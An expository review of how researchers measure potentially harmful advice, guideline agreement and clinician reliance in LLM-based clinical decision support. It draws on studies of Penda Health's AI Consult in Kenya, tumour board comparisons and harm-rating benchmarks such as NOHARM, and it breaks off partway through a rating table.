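# Measuring harmful advice and clinician reliance in clinical decision support based on large language models

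## What happens between a model's advice and a patient's outcome

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces its history from the administrative and monitoring systems of the 1950s and 1960s to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which applied rules meant to imitate a specialist's reasoning.

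A rule-based reminder appears when a patient's record meets a fixed condition. For example, if the record shows a child with fever and no malaria test, the system prompts the clinician to test. Such reminders can work very well for the conditions they cover. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for some common conditions into its patient record in 2019 and 2020. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within 12 months, helped by other concurrent quality work. But the trees covered few conditions, and clinicians still had gaps in history taking and diagnosis that the trees did not address. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*,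 list rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinical routine among the limits of rule-based tools in low- and middle-income countries.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and generates written answers. It can take a clinician's free-text note on almost any complaint and list possible diagnoses, suggest a test or comment on the chosen drug, even though nobody has written a rule for that case. But nobody can check the model line by line before clinicians use it with patients, as an engineer can check a rule. Its output may contain invented facts. It may also suit hospitals in rich countries, the source of most training data, better than a clinic in Nairobi.

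Clinicians have taken up these tools quickly. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of research published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes. Surveys cover AI use more broadly but less precisely. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81% of US physicians, which combines the 72% who use at least one AI application with 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. Many of those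 applications are clerical. The figure was 39% for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17% for help with diagnosis.

These figures all measure how much the tools are used. Anupam Jena, the *JAMA* study's corresponding author, said that information on how the tools affect patients is still limited. Query counts can't show those effects, because much has to happen between a query and a patient's recovery.

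### AI Consult

AI Consult, an LLM tool inside Penda Health's patient record, recurs throughout research on the gap between a model's advice and a patient's outcome because researchers have studied it in three different ways in the same clinics. Penda runs 16 clinics, which record over 1,000 visits a day. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a non-physician clinician licensed to diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of academic training and a year's internship. Both versions of AI Consult have used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

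Version 1, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician requested it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe how this worked. The clinician clicked a button during the visit and chose one of several ready-made prompts, from a full consultation to a short summary or a management plan. The software attached the visit's clinical data, with identifying details removed. The model's feedback appeared in a text box, and the clinician could use or ignore it. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of consultations and requested no feedback in the rest.

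Penda rebuilt the tool for January 2025 so that clinicians would not have to request its advice. Version 2 runs in the background each time the clinician fills in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but need not act on.

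Much of the design work went into timing and alert thresholds. Penda first tried running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. Clinicians also began to ignore red alerts when there were too many. Because speed mattered, Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at length before answering.

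### Six links, and one invented patient

Six stages connect the model to the patient: the clinician's first draft of the note, the model's advice, whether the clinician reads it, the decision, the action, and the patient's outcome. In every study of these tools, researchers measure some of these stages and have to guess at the others.

In an invented case, a woman of 27 comes to a clinic with two days of pain low on one side of her abdomen. Her last period was seven weeks ago. The clinical officer suspects a urinary infection and plans to prescribe an antibiotic. She actually has an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can rupture and cause fatal bleeding. Good advice from the model would be to test for pregnancy now and, if the test is positive, send her to hospital the same day. In another version of the visit, the model gives the harmful advice to treat the suspected infection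 and see her again in a week.

| Link | How the harmful advice can stop | How the good advice can stop |
|---|---|---|
| First note | The officer records the missed period, and the model never produces the advice. | The officer leaves out the missed period, and the model's output does not mention pregnancy. |
| Advice | The officer adds the missed period later, and a fresh run replaces the advice with a warning. | The warning appears only after the woman has left for the pharmacy. |
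| Reading | The advice sits behind a yellow bell that the officer does not open. | The officer closes the red pop-up without reading it. |
| Decision | The officer reads the advice, thinks of pregnancy and rejects it. | The officer reads the advice and stays with the infection. |
| Action | The officer accepts the advice, but a pharmacist asks about pregnancy and sends her back. | The officer agrees to refer her, but she cannot pay for the journey. |
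| Outcome | She goes home, gets worse that night and reaches a hospital in time. | She goes to hospital at once, but the rupture comes first. |

The woman is fictional, but several of these breaks happen in real clinics. Penda's staff found that some clinicians wrote up visits afterwards, so a patient might already have collected the medicines by the time the advice appeared. The staff coached clinicians to type during the visit instead. They also added examples to the prompt to make missing vital signs trigger a red alert, since incomplete notes lead to poor advice.

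Reading is the hardest step to observe. Korom and colleagues point out that a clinician who leaves a red alert unresolved may not have seen it, may have seen it without reading it, or may have read it and chosen to do otherwise. The record looks the same in all three cases, but they call for different remedies. Clinicians may also read only part of the advice. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases and found that they tended to scan an LLM's answer for a single confirming cue and move on. A clinician who reads this way could miss a warning in the third paragraph of a reply that otherwise agrees with them.

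Agweyu and colleagues describe one real case in which the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation and made the right diagnosis and referral, and another in which the clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

### Harm, reliance and outcomes

Most disagreements in this field come from treating a finding about one step between advice and outcome as if it were about another, so the terms need to be precise.

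Advice is *potentially harmful* if a rater judges that it could injure a patient whose care followed it. *Actual harm* requires an injured patient and a reason to think that the advice contributed. The harmful advice in the invented case is still potentially harmful in the rows of the table where the woman is unharmed. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) put 100 real questions from primary care doctors to 31 LLMs and scored the answers against specialists' ratings of each possible action. They measured only potential harm, since no patient's care depended on the answers.

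Wu and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, which recommend something harmful, such as a dangerous drug, from errors of omission, which leave out something the patient needs, such as a pregnancy test. A clinician cannot follow advice that is absent, so omitting the test hurts the patient only if the clinician would also have forgotten it, or takes its absence as a sign that it isn't needed.

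*Adoption* means that the model's advice appears in the clinician's final record or action, and *reliance* means that the advice caused the decision. Adoption is easy to count, but reliance isn't, because the clinician might have made the same decision without the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. When the two agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the AI influenced it.

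Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the recommendations that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns and found that some only endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's first note. Such a treatment will very likely be in the final note as well, so a reviewer could count it as adopted harmful advice, even though the model had at most failed to correct the clinician.

Clinicians sometimes say directly that they relied on a model's advice. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a child whom Njeri, a clinician at Penda, referred to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri credited AI Consult and called the problem "something I would have missed on any other day". This is better evidence of reliance than a changed record would be, but it is still one person's belief about what would have happened without the tool, and clinicians have less reason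 to remember the alerts that made no difference.

*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice and so making an error one would otherwise have avoided. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice that one needed. Both definitions depend on what the clinician would have done alone, but some researchers drop that condition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the stricter definition, in which the person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. If the clinical officer had wrongly settled on a urinary infection before the harmful advice appeared, the case would count as over-reliance under the looser definition but not under the stricter one. The stricter definition seems better suited to questions about harm because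 it identifies the injuries that would not have happened without the tool, but it requires recording the clinician's own answer first. Most of what researchers know about measuring reliance comes from outside the clinic; 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used novices.

Guo and colleagues point out that a clinician will sometimes make an error by following advice from a source that is nearly always right, and may still have made the sensible choice given the information available. Whether a clinician relies too much on advice therefore has to be judged from a pattern of decisions rather than a single bad case.

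*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking, is one cause of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis link it to a belief that the system is superior to the user. It can get worse as models improve. Wu and colleagues note that errors are more likely to go undetected when a model is generally accurate. A green tick carries some of the same risk if clinicians stop checking when they see one. Causes of under-reliance include confidence in one's own judgement and a dislike of advice from algorithms. At Penda, clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool after it suggested things that did not fit their setting, such as drugs they could not get. A few bad suggestions may therefore lead clinicians to ignore good ones.

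A *process measure* records what the clinician did in the consultation, such as the diagnosis, the test ordered or the treatment chosen. A *patient outcome* is what happened to the patient afterwards. Researchers often settle for process measures because outcomes are slow to collect and, in primary care, mostly good whatever the clinician does. Many coughs and fevers clear up even with the wrong treatment. Deaths and hospital admissions are rare, and Agweyu and colleagues, in their randomised trial of AI Consult, cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients. Better treatment plans should eventually lead to healthier patients, but a study that measures only the plans does not test that assumption.

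### What each kind of study can show

A *retrospective* study uses records of care already given. In a *prospective* study, the researchers decide what to measure before the consultations take place. A study is *observational* if the researchers watch clinicians use a tool as they please, and *randomised* if chance decides who has it. The two distinctions are independent. The record review of AI Consult version 1 was retrospective and observational. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, planned a prospective but observational study in Rwanda, using audio recordings of community health workers' consultations with patients. The trial of version 2 was prospective and randomised, and chance decided whether each clinical officer worked with the tool for all of that officer's patients or for none. Penda's earlier rollout of version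 2 falls somewhere in between: Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic as part of its own quality work, and the researchers relied on data that the clinics routinely collect.

In a retrospective observational review, researchers have the first note, the advice and the final record, and they infer the decision and the action from these. They cannot tell whether the clinician read the advice unless the software logged it, and outcome data are patchy because patients who recover or go elsewhere leave little trace in the record. The review also cannot prove that the advice caused a change, because the clinician may have already planned the change but not yet typed it. A prospective observational study can fill some of these gaps, since researchers can ask for the clinician's own answer before the advice appears or telephone the patient a week later. But if clinicians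 choose when to use the tool, they may save it for harder cases, and a simple comparison of outcomes would then make it look worse than it is. Randomising access to the tool removes that problem, and with enough clinicians and patients, researchers can attribute a difference in actions or outcomes to having the tool. However, this measures the combined effect of every step from advice to outcome. If outcomes do not differ, the comparison alone cannot show whether the advice was poor, the clinicians ignored it, or the patients would have recovered anyway. To find out at which step the advice stopped having an effect, researchers have to review the alerts and notes from each visit.

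## Scoring advice against clinical guidelines

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a professional society or health authority draws up from research evidence. In many studies of LLM advice, researchers first check whether the advice agrees with a guideline. This comparison is inexpensive because it doesn't require following patients, and it produces a percentage that is easy to quote. But the percentage depends on choices the researchers make before anyone reads the model's output.

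### From a case to a percentage

Researchers first choose a guideline and an edition of it. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the records of 30 patients who had had surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel at a German hospital. The hospital's tumour board, where specialists agree on each cancer patient's treatment, had already decided what should follow the operation. Two of the three German guidelines changed during the study period, so the researchers judged each case by the edition in force on the day the board met. Otherwise the model could have been marked down for advice that was correct at the time.

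Scores also depend on which country's guidelines are used. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, built paired test cases from the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. With no guideline text to consult, seven Gemini models scored on average 11 percentage points higher on the US versions. A high score against US guidance may therefore overstate how well a model suits a clinic outside the US.

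Researchers then give the model each case, with or without the guidelines. Krollmann and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a structured summary of each patient and loaded the guidelines into its workspace, which tested whether it could find and apply the right passage. Supplying only the case tests what the model retains from training. Krollmann and colleagues also ran every case three times, on different days, and took the majority answer. They compared the answers with German, European and American guidelines, which made 90 combinations of case and guideline. The three runs did not all match in 29 of these, so a clinician who asks only once may get an answer that differs from the majority.

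A rater then has to split the advice into separate recommendations and grade each one. Suppose the guideline for the invented woman with the missed period calls for a pregnancy test and, if it is positive, referral to hospital the same day. The model advises a pregnancy test, referral within a week if it is positive, and paracetamol. The rater would grade the test as full agreement. The referral might count as partial agreement because only the timing is wrong, though a stricter rater could grade a week's delay with a possible ectopic pregnancy as no agreement. If the guideline does not mention paracetamol, the rater needs a rule for advice the guideline does not cover.

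Raters also need a rule for omissions. A rater who graded only what the model wrote would not notice if it had never mentioned pregnancy. To catch omissions, the rater has to check the advice for each item on the guideline's list.

Krollmann and colleagues had one surgical oncologist write out what the guideline recommended for each patient and a second, independent one compare the model's answer with it. They separated major components of treatment, such as surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy, from minor ones, such as the order of treatments or the length of a course. An answer was in full agreement if both the major and minor components matched the guideline. It was a minor deviation if the main strategy matched but at least one detail differed, and a major deviation if the main strategy differed or the model gave no clear recommendation where the guideline had one.

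GPT-5.4 agreed fully in 21 of the 30 cases, with four minor and five major deviations. The researchers report this as 70% agreement. If they had also counted the minor deviations as agreement, the figure would have been 83% for the same advice.

Merging can also change how two models compare. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models against the tumour board's decisions for 300 patients with bowel cancer at a Turkish hospital. Gemini 2.5 had US National Cancer Institute guidance in its prompt. MedGemma, a smaller medical model that hospitals can run on their own computers, had no guideline text. The table below gives MedGemma's results at the setting its developers recommend.

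| Model and cases | Full agreement | Full or partial agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 30 gastrointestinal cancers, against the guideline | 70% | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5, 300 bowel cancers, against the board | 81.7% | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| MedGemma, the same 300 bowel cancers | 57.0% | 78.3% | 21.7% |

Gemini leads MedGemma by about 25 points when only full agreement counts. The lead shrinks to 11 points when partial matches are counted together with full agreement, because so many of MedGemma's answers were partial matches.

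It seems reasonable to merge partial with full agreement when both describe acceptable advice. Farzaliyeva and colleagues defined partial agreement as advice that was clinically acceptable but differed from the tumour board's in order, intensity or scope. Merging becomes a problem when readers don't know what counted as agreement. Farzaliyeva and colleagues point out that earlier studies of IBM's Watson for Oncology counted the system as agreeing with a tumour board even if it had listed the board's choice only "for consideration". Bergamaschi and colleagues give their top grade to an equivalent drug from the same class as well as to an exact match. Readers need to know how the grades were defined to interpret any headline figure, including the 99% alignment that reviewers found when Kenyan clinicians used AI Consult with real patients.

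### Kenyan clinicians and five models

A model's score is easier to interpret next to clinicians' scores on the same cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compares five LLMs with Kenyan medical graduates, who answered by hand, on 507 vignettes, or short written cases, that Kenyan nurses based on their own practice. Two experienced family physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including alignment with established medical guidelines and evidence, without being told where it came from. If their scores were a point apart, the lower one counted.

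The clinicians averaged 2.86 for guideline alignment, while the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest. For avoiding omissions of critical information, the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

These differences are large, but the two groups had different tasks. The clinicians wrote as if advising a nurse, and could assume the nurse knew the basics. The prompt for the models described a professor of primary healthcare and asked for local guidelines where appropriate. The clinicians' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A longer answer has more room for the doses, tests and warnings that a rater looks for, so length probably explains part of the gap. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience, and the raters often disagreed with each other. Mwaniki and colleagues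 caution that a low score may reflect a sensible allowance for the drugs a clinic stocks and what its patients can pay, rather than a lack of competence.

Bergamaschi and colleagues found something similar when nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases. Only 50.5% of the plans earned the top grade, mainly because the physicians left things out. More than half of the cases belonged to hospital or specialist care, and busy doctors tend to write down the next few steps rather than everything a reference work lists. After the physicians saw advice from Gemini and revised their plans, 70.0% earned the top grade. Much of what they added was further tests, possible diagnoses and counselling. Some of those additions would help a patient, but this kind of score depends on how complete the written plan is, and a clinician can know that a test is needed without writing it down.

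### Tumour boards as the standard

Cancer researchers often compare a model's advice with a tumour board's decision, either instead of a guideline or alongside one. The board decides for one real patient, and its specialists can weigh factors that no guideline covers.

In the Turkish study, Gemini's rate of full agreement with the board was 81.7% overall, but it was lower among the nine patients for whom the board chose surgery or another procedure. Gemini's advice matched the board's for three of them, and for the other six it recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer rather than cure it. MedGemma recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of the 84 patients whom the board had decided to monitor. The reviewers rated 2.3% of Gemini's recommendations and 12.3% of MedGemma's as harmful. They did not know which model had produced which answer, but they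 were senior members of the same board whose decisions served as the standard, so they may have favoured its view. The comparison between the models is also uneven because only Gemini had the guideline text.

All of these cases were retrospective, so the researchers could assemble a complete file for each patient. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, worked prospectively with a board in Mainz, Germany, and used whatever information the referring doctors had submitted. Two small models ran on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital. The board discussed each of 17 patients as usual and reached a decision before seeing the models' advice. The ethics committee insisted on this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

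Agreement with the board depended heavily on how detailed the question was. Google's gemma-3-12b matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 94% of cases, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so in 59%. On the choice of first-line treatment, gemma matched the board in 35% of cases and gpt-oss in 41%. Asking only the first question would have given a much better impression of gemma. Much of gpt-oss's lower score on that question came from seven cases in which it suggested more examinations instead of a treatment. Board members flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of gemma and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss.

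The board changed one decision, adding an examination after Gemma's output mentioned an incidental scan finding that nobody had followed up. This was the most useful thing either model produced, but a score for agreement with the board's original decision would give the model no credit for it. The percentages are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform, because the study covered only 17 patients and two small models that were told to follow guidelines but not given the text. The changed decision is better evidence that treating a board as always right can hide a benefit.

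### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

Written cases usually give the model all the information at once and ask for one answer, whereas in a clinic, information comes out over several exchanges and the clinician has to notice when a guideline applies. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a model detects the relevant guideline and whether it adheres to it. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published since 2015 and used an LLM to write a conversation around each one, in which a simulated clinician puts the recommendation into practice.

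In the detection test, the model reads a whole conversation, identifies the recommendation in it and names the guideline it came from. In the adherence test, the researchers cut the same conversation off just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next turn. Another LLM then checks whether that turn contains the recommended action.

Eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but adhered to only 21.8% to 63.2%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest detection rate, 89.6%, but adhered to 50.0%, while GPT-5 detected 79.5% and had the highest adherence rate, 63.2%. A test of what guidelines contain would therefore have ranked DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 adhered to more of the recommendations when giving advice.

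The models named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7% of the recommendations, so a guideline title in a model's answer is poor evidence that the advice came from that guideline. Tan and colleagues also analyzed separately the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model detected a larger share of these than of the full set but adhered to a smaller share. GPT-5's adherence was slightly lower, at 61.3%, while the small model Llama 3 8B dropped from 21.8% to 16.7%.

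The automatic grading was fairly reliable when clinicians checked it, but it could be too lenient. One guideline recommends the drug tebentafusp for advanced melanoma of the eye. GPT-4o's reply described newer treatments such as immunotherapy as a possible option, and the grading model passed it because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. The test can also be too strict. The recommended action must appear in the model's next turn, so a model that sensibly asked one more question first might fail.

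Newer models do better, at least on single-turn cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash earned the top grade on 83.1% of the 3,200 main cases that Bergamaschi and colleagues generated, without being given any guideline text. That test differs too much from Tan and colleagues' for the two figures to measure progress, but in both tests models did worse at choosing investigations and treatments than at listing possible diagnoses. When the researchers supplied only the relevant extract, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2%, and every model did worse with the full document than with the extract. A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and the model has to find the recommendations that apply to the patient in the case.

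### Advice that fits the guideline but not the patient

*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how advice that fits a guideline can differ from advice that satisfies a doctor. It studied intensive care patients whose breathing was failing and who might soon need a tube in the windpipe and a ventilator. To avoid that, doctors can give high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, which pushes air in through a mask. A statistical model first predicted which would work better for each patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the prediction with the patient's notes, recent measurements and a summary of two guidelines, and gave a final recommendation with reasons.

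Three critical care physicians reviewed recommendations for 20 cases, which the researchers had chosen to be varied and difficult. They judged that 19 of the recommendations (95%) followed the guidelines, but they agreed overall with only 13 (65%). So at least six of the seven recommendations they did not agree with followed the guidelines.

Some patients had conditions that can make mask ventilation dangerous, such as vomiting blood, confusion or failure of the right side of the heart. The LLM did not recognise these as reasons against the mask. Lu and colleagues had deliberately not emphasised such contraindications in the prompt, because many need a bedside check, and they planned for clinicians to go through a list before acting. The reviewers also found important clinical information missing from the explanation in six cases and clinically significant errors in three. They thought the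 errors in two cases could lead to severe harm or death.

In several cases either treatment was acceptable, and the physicians also disagreed with each other. Individually, they agreed with 17, 14 and 15 of the 20 recommendations. The 65% therefore reflects both errors and ordinary differences of opinion, and it can't be taken as the rate for typical patients because the 20 cases were deliberately hard. But the six or more rejected recommendations show that a high alignment score doesn't establish that the advice is safe.

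Wrong facts about the patient can have the same effect. In Buhr and colleagues' study, surgeons had examined a patient's throat under anaesthetic and taken samples, and a model treated this as an operation to remove the tumour. Advice based on that mistake might match the guideline for patients whose tumour has been removed, which would not apply to this patient. The models also sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents.

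Guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time, so they are hard to apply to patients with several conditions. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate medical AI, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) discuss a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium. Her diltiazem was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was lowering her potassium further. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, it recommended increasing the furosemide, in an answer labelled guideline-directed. The recommendation also left her with a complicated set of pills, although the case description said that she often failed to take them.

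Mwaniki and colleagues note another limit, which is that advice to use a guideline's first-choice drug can be useless in a rural clinic that doesn't stock it. The patient may go without treatment while the clinician looks for the drug.

Guidance also goes out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 cases around recent changes to *BMJ Best Practice*. With no text supplied, the models followed the new guidance in 70.9% of cases on average. Supplying the updated edition raised this by 15 points, while supplying the old one lowered every model's score below what it achieved with no text. A hospital that loads a guideline into its tool and forgets to update it could therefore get worse advice than if it had loaded nothing. Scoring the tool against the same old edition would hide the problem, because the advice would closely match that edition.

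The last problem is whether advice is worded as cautiously as the guideline. Guideline panels label many recommendations as weak because the evidence is uncertain or the right choice depends on the patient. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 preserved that caution, using a case written for each of 59 statements in four European guidelines on bowel endoscopy. Three experts judged separately whether each answer had the right content and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and its evidence.

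The content was right for 54 of the 59 statements (91.5%), but the wording was suitable for only 44 (74.6%). GPT-5 got the content right for 14 of the 15 weak recommendations but the wording right for only five. Its typical error was writing "should" or "must" where the panel had left the choice open. A clinician who reads "must" has less reason to ask whether the patient would prefer to wait, and an ordinary alignment score would count the answer as correct.

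This fault, at least, seems easy to reduce. When Maida and colleagues told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, the rate of suitable wording rose to 94.9%. The experts had to know how strong each recommendation was to judge the wording, and the researchers took only one answer per question. The improvement is also partly expected, because the instruction told the model exactly what the raters would look for. Still, a developer could add the same instruction to a clinical tool with almost no effort.

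### Whether guidelines are the right standard

Advice can depart from a guideline and still be right. The German tumour board fully followed the guidelines in 21 of 30 cases, the same 70% as GPT-5.4. Both did so in 17 cases, and the model made a major deviation in only one case where the board had followed the guideline fully. Krollmann and colleagues take this to mean that many departures reflect difficult or discretionary decisions. After surgery for some bowel cancers, for example, the guideline allows either chemotherapy or monitoring, and the choice may depend on how frail the patient is. The score doesn't show whether the board's other departures were good judgement, mistakes or incomplete documentation, but it would be odd to treat them as expertise and the model's departures as errors.

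Doctors often depart from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies that found only 55% to 60% agreement with guidelines in practice. Ignorance or outdated training surely explains some of this. They also cite a study in which doctors appeared to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own families, which suggests that doctors sometimes depart from guidelines to take more care. Under American law, following a guideline can help a doctor defend against a malpractice claim, but departing from one does not in itself show malpractice.

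The best argument for scoring against guidelines is that the alternatives are mostly worse. Bergamaschi and colleagues accept that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from standard care, but see guidance as a shared baseline. It draws on far more evidence than any single rater has seen, and anyone can look up the text and challenge a score. Without such a text, a model's score would depend on who graded it, as the three physicians in the respiratory study show. A written standard also lets researchers generate thousands of test cases and rerun them whenever a new model or a new edition of the guideline comes out. Most of the errors that alignment scoring catches are real, such as a missed pregnancy test or a contraindicated drug that the guideline names.

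Kaul and Khurshid object that agreement with a guideline shows only that a model matches what people have written about treatment, while the purpose of treatment is to make patients better. Of the 789 evaluations of LLMs on treatment planning that they examined, 702 (89%) treated guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 clinical evaluations in the review they drew on were reusable tests of treatment that used real outcomes. They argue that a model scored against guidelines would lose marks for finding a better treatment than the guidelines recommend. They want researchers to test whether models can predict the results of randomised trials and, where no trial exists, to test them against records of what happened to real patients.

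The objection is right about what alignment leaves out, but outcome records are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues compared their system's recommendations with what happened to patients. Among those for whom it recommended high-flow oxygen, 24% of the 188 who received it later needed a ventilator, compared with 53% of the 17 who received mask ventilation instead. This large difference favors the system's recommendation, but the mask group was very small, and doctors may have chosen the mask for those patients because they were already sicker.

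## Rating potential harm, and how far the raters agree

A score for guideline agreement counts a forgotten leaflet and a forgotten pregnancy test as one omission each, though only the missed test could lead to a patient's death. To distinguish such mistakes, researchers ask clinicians how badly the advice could hurt a patient whose care followed it. The harm rates quoted for these tools come from those ratings. They are less reliable than they look, because doctors who read the same record often disagree about whether it contains a mistake at all.

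### Likelihood and severity

A rater has to consider both the likelihood and the severity of an injury, and one can be high while the other is low. An unneeded antibiotic will quite often upset a patient's stomach, but that harm is mild. If the invented woman with the missed period were treated for a urinary infection, the same decision would do little damage to most women with her symptoms, but it could kill one who has an ectopic pregnancy.

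In the study by Agweyu and colleagues, the Kenyan physicians who reviewed version 1 of AI Consult rated the likelihood and severity of harm separately whenever they found a safety concern in a clinician's first note. Likelihood could be none, low, moderate or guaranteed, and severity could be mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. They found a concern in 547 of 1,469 notes (37%), but rated it severe or life-threatening in only 137 (9% of all notes). Either percentage could accurately be reported as the share of unsafe notes, depending on which concerns are counted. In 51 of the 547 notes, the physicians rated the likelihood of harm as none, so a "safety concern" did not always mean that the rater expected harm.

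The same physicians rated concerns about the model's advice on a coarser scale, as either major or minor. They judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, including 37 (2.5% of all responses) that raised a major concern.

The Turkish tumour board study used three grades. Farzaliyeva and colleagues called advice harmful if it carried a plausible risk of clinically meaningful harm, and potentially risky if it could delay the right treatment, lead to second-best care or call for extra caution. The raters judged 2.3% of Gemini's recommendations harmful and another 14% potentially risky, so merging the two grades would make the reported rate of harm seven times as high.

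### Recommendations, responses and cases

The harm rate also depends on what the researchers count. Suppose they put 100 cases to a model three times each, and every response contains ten recommendations. Raters flag 30 recommendations as harmful, spread across 24 responses to 15 cases. The harm rate is 1% if the researchers count recommendations (30 of 3,000), 8% if they count responses (24 of 300) and 15% if they count cases (15 of 100).

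A clinician who asks once and follows everything in the answer faces the 8% risk. The rate per case measures how many kinds of patient the model can fail, and it can only rise as researchers run the model more often. The rate per recommendation makes the model look safest, and adding harmless advice to an answer lowers it.

In the Kenyan review, clinicians sometimes asked for advice more than once in a consultation, so the 1,469 consultations produced 1,880 responses. Raters assessed only the first response in each consultation. The 7.8% is therefore a rate per consultation and excludes any harmful advice that appeared only when the clinician asked again.

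A rate per recommendation can't include omissions, because something the model left out isn't among its recommendations. Researchers have to count omissions against a list of what the patient needed, or else mark the whole response as failed. *WHBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on women's health, does the latter, counting a response as harmful if it contains any unsafe recommendation or unsafe omission. Under that rule, the share of harmful responses ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long and mostly sound answer fails if it lacks one necessary warning, so Gemini's figure doesn't mean that nine in ten of its recommendations were dangerous.

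### NOHARM

The NOHARM benchmark (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) deals with omissions by having experts rate possible actions before any model has answered. Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. Three physicians picked 149 candidate cases and altered details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect the patients' identities. A case was included only if every specialist reviewing it approved both the case and its recommended care. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

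The researchers listed what a doctor might plausibly do in each case by asking eight LLMs for good and bad recommendations. This gave 17,278 options, which they merged into 4,249. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. The scale combines the World Health Organization's definitions of severity with an established method for rating whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms.

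| Rating | Judgement | Error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The action should be recommended | Leaving it out (omission) | 9 severe, 8 moderate, 7 mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
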